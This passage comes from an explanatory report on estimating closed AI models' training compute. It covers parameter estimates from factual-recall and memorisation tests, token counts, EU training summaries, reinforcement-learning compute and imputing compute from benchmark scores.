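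Refusals cause a different error. Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that answers wrongly, even if the fact is in its parameters. Anthropic's Claude models decline often, and recent ones do so more than earlier ones. With reasoning mode off, Li's line puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 890 billion parameters, Opus 4.6 at 1.3 trillion, Opus 4.7 at 540 billion and Opus 4.8 at 240 billion. Li does not believe Anthropic's models are shrinking. If a wrong answer loses two points instead of none (with the floor in place), the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 540 billion to 1.5 trillion, because a model that declines now gains on models that guess. The same change lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that almost always guesses, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

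An earlier pair of Anthropic models shows how far refusals can lower a score. On the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 per cent of the questions and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85 per cent. Their total scores were 72.6 and 51.1 per cent. On the line, those scores would put the newer model at about 50 billion parameters and the older one at more than 20 times that. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse heavily as lower bounds. A model that refuses may plausibly still hold the facts, but its answers give no evidence either way.

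### Memorised texts

Nikolić's test is harder to refuse because it prompts the model for the next word of a famous text. Nearly every developer trains on web data that contains *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the Bible many times over. Larger models reproduce such texts more accurately, and the difference is easy to measure when the prompt is a fragment of a few words.

The test uses 37 popular texts and fragments of 4 to 24 words. For each text and fragment length, it sends the model 100 fragments, each with five wordings of the request, and gives credit if any of the five replies is correct. Four obscure texts serve as a baseline. The test takes about 123,000 requests and a few million tokens, tens of thousands of times fewer than NightVision needs.

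The method assumes that all developers' training data contain the popular texts to about the same extent. Nikolić could not inspect the data, so he checked whether the same texts were easy for different models. The models' rankings of the 37 texts agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91 between two models. For the four obscure texts, the average was 0.43.

Nikolić uses the results to infer model size in two ways. The first combines all of a model's accuracy figures into a single index and predicts size from a curve fitted to 19 dense open-weight models. When he held out each model in turn, every prediction fell within a factor of 2 of the true size. The second compares two models text by text and tests whether one is consistently better. A significant lead is evidence that the better model is larger, and this inference was correct about 90 per cent of the time for the 19 models.

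Outsiders do not know whether a closed model is dense or a mixture of experts, and the curve fits only dense models, so Nikolić claims only a lower bound on the total parameter count. The bound is the greater of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the closed model beats. It was below the true total for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models he tested.

The lower bounds were often far below the true parameter count, ranging from 11 to 86 per cent of it. Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro each have about a trillion parameters, but their bounds were 405 billion and 111 billion. One bound was valid only because the curve's estimate was halved. The curve put a model with 176 billion parameters at 302 billion, and half of that is 151 billion. All sixteen bounds held, but that result is also compatible with a failure rate of about one in six.

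For closed models, the bounds include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4 and 111 billion for each of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The Sonnet 4 bound is about eight times the figure from Li's line, which supports Li's view that refusals had hidden much of the model's knowledge. For GPT-4.1, Li's estimate of 2.2 trillion is about 20 times Nikolić's bound. The two are compatible, but a bound that low does little to narrow the range of possible sizes.

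The identical figures for OpenAI's models are weak evidence for Nikolić's view that the company has stopped adding parameters. Pairwise comparison can only return the size of a model in the reference set, and 111 billion is the size of Cohere's Command A. Any model that beats Command A but not the next one up is estimated at 111 billion parameters, as MiMo-V2-Pro was, even though it has a trillion. Several Anthropic and Google models cluster at 405 billion, probably because the largest dense models in the set are that size.

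The method also cannot be used on many of the models that regulators care about most. It requires reasoning to be switched off, because a model that reasons first could do better than its memory alone would allow. Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o-series do not let users switch reasoning off. The bound would also be too low for a model trained to suppress famous texts, for instance because of copyright.

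### From total to active parameters

Training compute for a mixture-of-experts model depends only on its active parameters, so even an exact count of a closed model's total parameters would be the wrong input for the compute formula. A test of the model's knowledge measures the total, because the model stores facts across all its experts.

Li's data reflect this. Among 41 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67 per cent of the variation in scores and active parameters 41 per cent. The difference is somewhat exaggerated because most of these models have similar active counts, which makes any relationship look weaker. In the first version of the paper, the median error in predicting a model's size was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. The similar active counts also make the second figure less useful, because a guess near the middle is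 rarely far wrong for these models, while a closed model may lie well outside their range.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, 18 times its active count. Other developers choose different ratios, and some open-weight models have both numbers in their names. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B has 300 billion parameters in total and 47 billion active, a ratio of about 6. The ratio for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is about 23. If two models had the same total and were trained on the same text, one with a ratio of 6 and the other 23, their training compute would differ by a factor of nearly 4.

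Applying these ratios to GPT-5.5's central estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters gives an active count of 200 to 730 billion. Across the full interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, the active count could be anywhere from 64 billion to 2.4 trillion, a nearly 40-fold range. Both ranges assume that OpenAI's design falls within the range of these open-weight models. A dense model would have a ratio of 1, meaning all its parameters are active.

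A lower bound on total parameters is especially easy to misuse because it can exceed the active count, which the compute formula uses. Nikolić's lower bound for DeepSeek-V3.1, a later version of DeepSeek-V3, is 405 billion. That is valid for the total but 11 times the active count, so using it in the formula would overstate compute by the same factor. An upper bound on the total is also an upper bound on the active count, because a model cannot use more parameters per token than it has.

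Price and speed depend mainly on the active parameters, because a chip must read and multiply them for each token. Inference economics therefore estimates a quantity closer to the one the formula needs, and an error of a factor of 2 or 3 in that estimate may matter less than the same error in the total. Li suggests combining this method with the factual test to narrow the range of sizes. Rough figures for the active and total parameters would also give the ratio between them, though the provider's profit margin and batch sizes would still be guesses.

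## How many tokens was it trained on, and what counts as training?

The model formula multiplies active parameters by training tokens. Outsiders have even less evidence about a closed model's token count than about its size, because the model's price, speed and answers don't depend directly on how much text the developer used. They therefore assume either a ratio of tokens to parameters or a number of tokens that is typical of other developers.

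### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind paper, examined how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training tokens. The researchers trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and about four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and that ratio became a rule of thumb.

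A derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why one ratio can suit every budget. A model's prediction error (its "loss") has a part that shrinks as parameters grow and a part that shrinks as tokens grow:

loss = fixed part + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so under a fixed budget, more of one means less of the other. In the experiments, α and β were nearly equal, at about 0.35. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is then (B ÷ A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the budget. With B about 2.85 times A, the ratio is about 20.

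If a model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, outsiders can estimate its training compute from its parameter count alone, as 6 × parameters × 20 × parameters, or 120 × parameters². Because the parameter count is squared, getting it wrong by a factor of 2 makes the compute estimate wrong by a factor of 4.

The larger problem is that developers don't follow the rule. It minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but a developer with many users also pays to run the model, and a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta used about 1,900 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 8B, compared with 1 or 2 for GPT-3 and Gopher.

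For a given amount of compute, moving away from 20 tokens per parameter raises a model's loss only slightly. The chip company Cerebras fitted a curve to the Chinchilla results in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), and by that curve a model trained at 200 tokens per parameter has a loss about 3 per cent higher than one trained at 20.

### What open-weight developers report

Some developers still publish their token counts. DeepSeek gives them for two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and a team from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University does so in *GLM-5* (2026). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the counts for two small open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 7B. The table adds Llama 3.1 405B for comparison.

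| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens before post-training | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 710 |
| Olmo 7B (2025) | 7 billion | 7 billion | 6.1 trillion | 870 |
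| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 |

The ratio of training tokens to active parameters varies almost a hundredfold across models. An outsider who knew a model's active parameter count exactly and assumed a ratio in the middle of the range, about 380, could still misestimate its training tokens by up to a factor of 10. Assuming a ratio of 20 would give an estimate 34 times too low for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

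The rule fits DeepSeek-V4-Pro better when applied to total parameters, which gives 21 tokens per parameter. That may well be a coincidence, since the same calculation gives 113 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The number of tokens varies much less than the ratio does. Guessing 14 trillion tokens for every model in the table, regardless of size, would be off by at most a factor of 2.4. DeepSeek used almost the same amount of text for its two V4 models, although one has nearly four times as many active parameters. Developers seem to gather as much good text as they can and use most of it whatever the model's size.

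The supply of good text probably keeps token counts close together. Many developers start from the same public web, and both DeepSeek and the GLM-5 team describe filtering it for quality. But the supply isn't a firm limit, because a developer can repeat text, buy private collections or have another model write more. Images and sound are also turned into tokens. Moonshot AI used about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images to train Kimi K2.5.

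For a closed frontier model released in 2026, 30 trillion tokens is a reasonable guess, and an error factor of 3 seems about right. That factor is a judgement, because all six models in the table are open-weight, and a company with ten times DeepSeek's budget could have spent the extra money on parameters, tokens or post-training.

### What the EU's training summaries disclose

EU law requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. For text, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives providers three ranges to choose from: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The Commission made the ranges very broad to protect trade secrets.

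In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked the top box for text, which means more than 10 trillion tokens. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 summaries and found six in the top box, including those for Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters.

A lower limit on the token count is still somewhat useful. The central estimate of GPT-5.5's size suggests 200 to 730 billion active parameters. Pre-training a model of that size on at least 10 trillion tokens would take at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. If GPT-5.5 has only 64 billion active parameters, the low end of the wider range, the minimum falls to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

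In the template, providers report the size of the data after cleaning and before training, so a provider that trained on the same text twice would count it once. Providers may also leave out "dynamic datasets", which may well include text a model generates during its own training.

When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, found 39 public summaries and believed another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with one. DeepSeek had none, but its technical report gives exact token counts, which are far more useful for estimating compute than a ticked box in a summary.

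### Why reinforcement learning is hard to count

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at each problem and learns from the ones that a program or another AI model scores highly. The model therefore produces most of the training text during training.

Suppose a developer has a million problems of 200 tokens each, or 200 million tokens. If the model makes 32 attempts at each problem and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 320 billion tokens. Ten rounds produce 3.2 trillion, 16,000 times as many as the problems contain. An outsider who obtained all the problems would still not know the number of attempts or their length. The length can also vary within one model. DeepSeek trained V4 to reason at several levels of effort, with a different penalty on long answers at each level.

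The compute per token also changes. Writing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter and learning from it takes six, so a token that the model writes and then learns from takes eight. If the developer throws an attempt away, each of its tokens takes only two. The models that score the attempts use compute too.

Counting chip-hours doesn't avoid the problem, because chips run at a smaller share of their peak speed when a model is generating text. In a study of developers' spending, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning.

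### How large is the post-training share?

xAI made the best-known claims when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a weaker source, reports that xAI spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. "As much" could refer to chip-hours or to FLOP. If it means chip-hours, and utilisation was in the middle of Epoch AI's two ranges, reinforcement learning performed only half as many FLOP as pre-training and made up a third of the total.

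Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. Epoch warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant. Those hours would yield 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed, or 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 at the usual 30 to 50 per cent utilisation. If half the hours went to reinforcement learning and the lower utilisation ranges apply, the total falls to 0.9 to 2.4 × 10^26.

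The total could therefore vary by a factor of 5 even if Epoch AI's estimate of the hours were correct. The bottom of the range is unlikely, because Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Figures for other models are very different. SmolLM3's developers reported 37.5 billion distinct tokens of post-training text, about 0.3 per cent of the number used before post-training. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

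The largest shares published in 2026 come from Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, which built its Composer models on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. In March, Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base model, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026). For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor's own training made up 85 per cent, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). Not all of that was reinforcement learning, because Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large collection of code, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

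If post-training made up anywhere from almost nothing to 85 per cent of the total, the total could be anywhere from 1 to nearly 7 times the pre-training figure. A middle guess of 2.6 times could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.6. The range for frontier developers is probably narrower, because Cursor is unusual in having specialised a finished model from another company. But frontier developers have also had reason to devote a larger share of their compute to post-training. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast must slow once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's compute budget.

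### What counts as training compute

Two people with the same complete records can still disagree about a model's total training compute. A post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter lists several kinds of compute that improve a model but are left out of the usual sum of pre-training and post-training.

**Synthetic data** is training text that another AI model wrote. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget, which the post calls a relatively extreme case. The EU counts this compute as part of training, but the Biden administration's rescinded order did not, and neither do Epoch AI's estimates.

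The compute used to generate synthetic training data can be hard to calculate, even for the developer. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the text for Microsoft's phi-4, and OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's size. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 wrote some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders don't know how much.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and can become much more capable than its own training compute suggests. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the compute. Meta used a larger model called Behemoth to help train the smaller Llama 4 models.

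Most rules count only the compute used to train the student model, according to the post. Including the teacher's training compute would better reflect the student's abilities, but a teacher with five students would then be counted in five totals, and an inspector who added up a developer's declarations would get more FLOP than the developer's chips had performed.

**Discarded runs and experiments.** Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean the compute of the final run. It thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, although GPT-5's final run was smaller. Developers also discard parts of successful runs. While training V4, DeepSeek sometimes had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model after the loss suddenly jumped. The model formula leaves out the lost work.

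When a model is built on an existing base model, Epoch AI includes the base model's pre-training in the total. A company that modifies someone else's model might count only its own work, and the EU template asks it to describe only the data it used for the modification.

BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 each contributed 7.5 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute. Kimi K2.5's 15 trillion tokens and 32 billion active parameters give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If that is 7.5 per cent, the total is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and Cursor's share is about 3.3 × 10^25. The last two figures hold only if Cursor's percentages refer to FLOP, not chip-hours.

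The definition of training matters most when a model is near a legal threshold, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro is. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, its pre-training works out to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent below the European threshold. In post-training, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist versions of the model for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, then trained a single final model to imitate them.

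Suppose there were four specialists, that each took 2 per cent of the pre-training compute, and that the final imitation stage took 1 per cent. These percentages are invented for illustration:

| | Final model only | Specialists included |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.70 × 10^24 | 9.70 × 10^24 |
| Four specialists | not counted | 0.78 × 10^24 |
| Final imitation stage | 0.10 × 10^24 | 0.10 × 10^24 |
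| Total FLOP | 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 |

An estimator can leave the specialists out, arguing that they are separate models DeepSeek used as teachers, or include them, arguing that the final model got its skills from their training. Both choices are defensible, and the two counts differ by just 8 per cent, but only the larger one is above 10^25 FLOP.

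## Can a model's performance reveal its training compute?

The model formula requires a parameter count and a token count, and outsiders have to guess both for a closed model. Anyone with access to the model can instead give it the same tests as models whose training compute is known, and assume that models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute.

### From scores back to compute

When researchers train the same design of model at several sizes, its prediction error (the loss) falls smoothly as compute grows. They call this regularity a scaling law. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, write it as:

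loss = A ÷ compute^β + fixed part

An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, then links the loss to the score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Very small models do no better than guessing, larger ones improve quickly, and the curve flattens near full marks. Together the two relations give an expected score for any amount of compute. Epoch AI reverses the calculation to estimate compute from a score, and calls this imputation.

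Truong and colleagues point out that the constants in these relations hold only for one model design and one benchmark. Nobody outside the developer knows the constants for a closed model, so outside estimates have to use constants from other companies' models.

Epoch AI used imputation to estimate the training compute of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models. It collected scores on benchmarks such as GPQA and MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, for models with known compute. For each benchmark, it fitted a sigmoid curve of score against compute and used the curve to find the compute that matched the score of the model being estimated. Its final estimate for a model is the median of these values across all benchmarks on which that model had a score.

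Newer models need less compute for the same score, so Epoch AI based its curves only on models that scored at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family. It left out reasoning models such as o1 altogether.

A simplified estimate from a single benchmark illustrates the method. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) finds that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP score little above chance on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25 per cent. Above 10^24 FLOP, the score rises by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4o scores 48 per cent, 23 points above chance. This corresponds to 23 ÷ 12, or about 1.9, tenfold increases above 10^24, so its estimated training compute is about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

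Epoch AI's median estimate over many benchmarks is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the single-benchmark estimate. An estimate from one benchmark is unreliable because a small change in score implies a large change in compute. On GPQA Diamond, five points correspond to a factor of 2.6 in compute. The slope is steeper on MATH Level 5, a set of hard school competition problems, where scores rise 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, so five points correspond to a factor of 2. But Denain finds that MATH Level 5 scores are much more scattered around the trend.

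To measure the method's error, Epoch AI held out models with known compute, fitted the curves to the rest and estimated the missing ones.

| Held-out model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
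| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

For the last three rows, Epoch AI held out the whole family. Across all its data, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI calls such estimates fairly speculative but still useful.

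Two of the seven estimates, for Qwen2.5 72B and the middle Llama model, were above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP when the models' true compute was below it. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2. Its developer got unusually good scores from little compute, and an outsider who sees only the scores can't distinguish that from a bigger training run.

### How fast the curve moves

Imputation assumes that equal scores mean equal compute. This assumption fails whenever developers find better methods. Denain gives DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 as examples of newer models that beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes such improvements as shifting the whole curve of performance against compute to the left, so that a given score takes less compute. A calibration based on last year's models therefore overestimates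 the compute used to train this year's.

By several estimates, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by close to 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: Epoch AI found 2.8×, or a halving about every eight months, Gundlach and colleagues found around 3× for open models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× in 2025. Epoch AI's figure comes from pre-training between 2012 and 2023, before reasoning models existed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 38 benchmarks on one scale and got somewhat higher estimates than earlier work.

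*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure for a different quantity. It estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, the author took the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through their compute over time. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year. A mean weighted by the author's judgement of each level's reliability gave about 60-fold.

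Suppose an outsider uses a calibration that is exactly one year old to estimate a new model's training compute at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how far off that estimate would be at each rate. The 6× row is an intermediate case, twice the long-run rate.

| Yearly fall in compute for the same score | True compute if the reading is 3 × 10^25 | Time until the drift alone reaches a factor of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
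| 3× | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 months |
| 6× | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 months |
| 16× | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 months |
| 60× | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 2 months |

The last column compares the drift with the method's average error of 2.2. Even at the slowest rate, drift after calibration adds as much error within nine months as the method started with, and always in the same direction.

The higher rates are disputed. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic objected that the results for individual levels, which range from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold fall per year, were too scattered to trust. The critic also argued that developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data over time, and that newer models gain from reasoning, which uses more compute for each answer. The author replied that dropping Llama 3.1 405B and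 Grok 3, which the critic had blamed for the result, lowered the weighted mean only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

The author and the critic ended up closer than they began. The author forecast a 20-fold drop over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 200-fold. The critic agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up, and predicted that the least compute needed to score 65 on the index would fall 13-fold, from 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2025 to about 3 × 10^23 a year later.

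Catch-up is faster than progress at the frontier partly because followers can learn from a finished model, for instance by training on text it generated. The higher rates therefore matter most for smaller developers, whose models are also the ones likely to be near a legal threshold. But not every new model is trained with the least compute possible for its level of performance, so an outsider who doesn't know a developer's efficiency has to allow for anything from last year's typical compute to this year's minimum.

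Refitting the curves every few months would help if there were enough recent models with known training compute. Frontier developers no longer publish their compute, so the curves have to be fitted mostly to open-weight models, and outsiders can't check that a closed developer's methods are equally efficient.

How well performance indicates training compute also depends on the benchmark. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open-weight models and six benchmarks to study how high the best models score at a given level of pre-training compute. They fitted a sigmoid to the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed, then checked whether it still held for models released in the next period. On four benchmarks, including GPQA and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models above the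 curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On MATH Level 5, the curve kept rising.

Most of the periods were only three months long, so the test could have missed a slow drift. Still, the pattern fits another of their results. Models fresh from pre-training score close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far behind them on mathematics and following instructions. Knowledge tests should therefore be a better guide to pre-training compute, just as obscure facts were a better guide to a model's size than ordinary test scores.

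### Reasoning raises scores without a larger run

Reasoning models show most clearly that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a sigmoid to OpenAI's models and finds that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1-high's score on GPQA Diamond. The actual increase in compute was most likely under 20 per cent, so an outsider who inferred o1's compute from its score would overestimate it by a factor of at least 7.

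The size of the overestimate depends heavily on which curve is used. Denain's trend for models from many developers rises by only 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. On that trend, the 29-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-high corresponds to 260 times GPT-4o's compute, or about 10^28 FLOP. That would be more than 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, the largest run on its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

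Part of the gain comes from training and part from the longer reasoning before each answer. Epoch AI tried to separate them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, by assuming it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. The two parts contributed about equally to a total gain that Epoch AI estimates at roughly tenfold, with a range of 1 to 100. If each contributed a factor of about 3, an estimate made with reasoning switched off would still be about three times too high.

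An outsider could instead use benchmarks on which reasoning barely helps. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked. The gain was small on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. But Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models score higher on GeoBench than their general ability predicts, and several Claude models score lower, perhaps because the companies have different priorities. Using fewer benchmarks makes the estimate more sensitive to such differences.

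Distillation causes a similar error. DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an early version of the company's reasoning model R1, so some of its ability came from compute outside its own pre-training run. Outsiders rarely know whether a model was distilled. Amodei said publicly that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an unusually direct statement for a closed developer.

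### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was clearly better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, although the exact numbers are uncertain. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

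Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Post-training took only a small share of the compute for most language models until late 2024, when the techniques behind reasoning models made it far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute by a factor of ten and get the same performance. In its example, a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by spending $20 million and $2 million with the new techniques. The estimate rests on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

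OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training problems take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster".

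Test scores would have led an outsider to the opposite conclusion, that GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5. On Ho and colleagues' combined scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-high is slightly smaller there, and their GPQA Diamond scores suggested a ninefold difference in compute. Imputing compute from scores would probably have put GPT-5 several times above GPT-4.5.

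The estimate for GPT-4.5 also looks too low. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently from benchmark scores, which is only 1.7 times its figure for GPT-4o. Epoch AI also gives an illustrative cost of $200 million, and its study of OpenAI's spending assumes that an hour on an H100 costs $1.50 to $3. At those prices and 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, $200 million buys between 0.7 and 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than the listed estimate. This is a weak check because the $200 million is a rough figure, but benchmark scores would understate the compute of a large model with little reasoning training, such as GPT-4.5.

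Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total. GPT-6 Astra's high scores don't show whether it used more compute, since GPT-5 also scored highly.

### Tests that models have mastered

Very low and very high benchmark scores reveal little about training compute. Ho and colleagues note that the best models get nearly everything right on most benchmarks within years or even months of their release. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a model has to get every token of an answer right and its chance of error on each token shrinks with the loss, halving the share of wrong answers takes about 90 times as much training compute.

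By that calculation, a model that scores 98 per cent used 90 times as much compute as one that scores 96 per cent. In the middle of the GPQA Diamond curve, a two-point difference corresponds to a factor of only about 1.5. A few mislabelled questions could produce a two-point difference, so scores that high can't give a sensible estimate of compute.

Harder benchmarks solve this problem, but fitting the curve requires models of known compute on its steep part, and most of those models score close to zero on a new, very hard benchmark. The models that do better are often closed, and their compute is unknown. Ho and colleagues' combined scale can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, but it measures only ability, so converting it to FLOP would still require models with published compute figures.

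### What a score can still show

Scores are most reliable for ranking models that one developer trained in the same way at about the same time. When Epoch AI held out the Llama 3 family, its estimates ranked the three models correctly but put the largest at 2.3 times the compute of the middle one, when the true ratio was 6. Scores can give the wrong order for models that share a name but not training methods, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

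A score can also give a rough minimum for training compute, because even the best methods need some. On Zhang and colleagues' curves, only the top 2 per cent of models with 10^24 FLOP of pre-training score above 54 per cent on MATH Level 5, and only the top 2 per cent score above 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro. A model well above both scores probably used more than 10^24 FLOP, unless its developer has found a better method than any in the data. The minimum falls as methods improve, so any estimate of it needs a date.

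For the most capable models, the minimum training compute implied by a score is too low to settle legal questions. In September 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index that MIRI's post uses, one of only two models in its data above 65. Its training used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under half the European threshold of 10^25. A rival with the same score might have used ten times as much, but the score alone could not prove that it had crossed the threshold.

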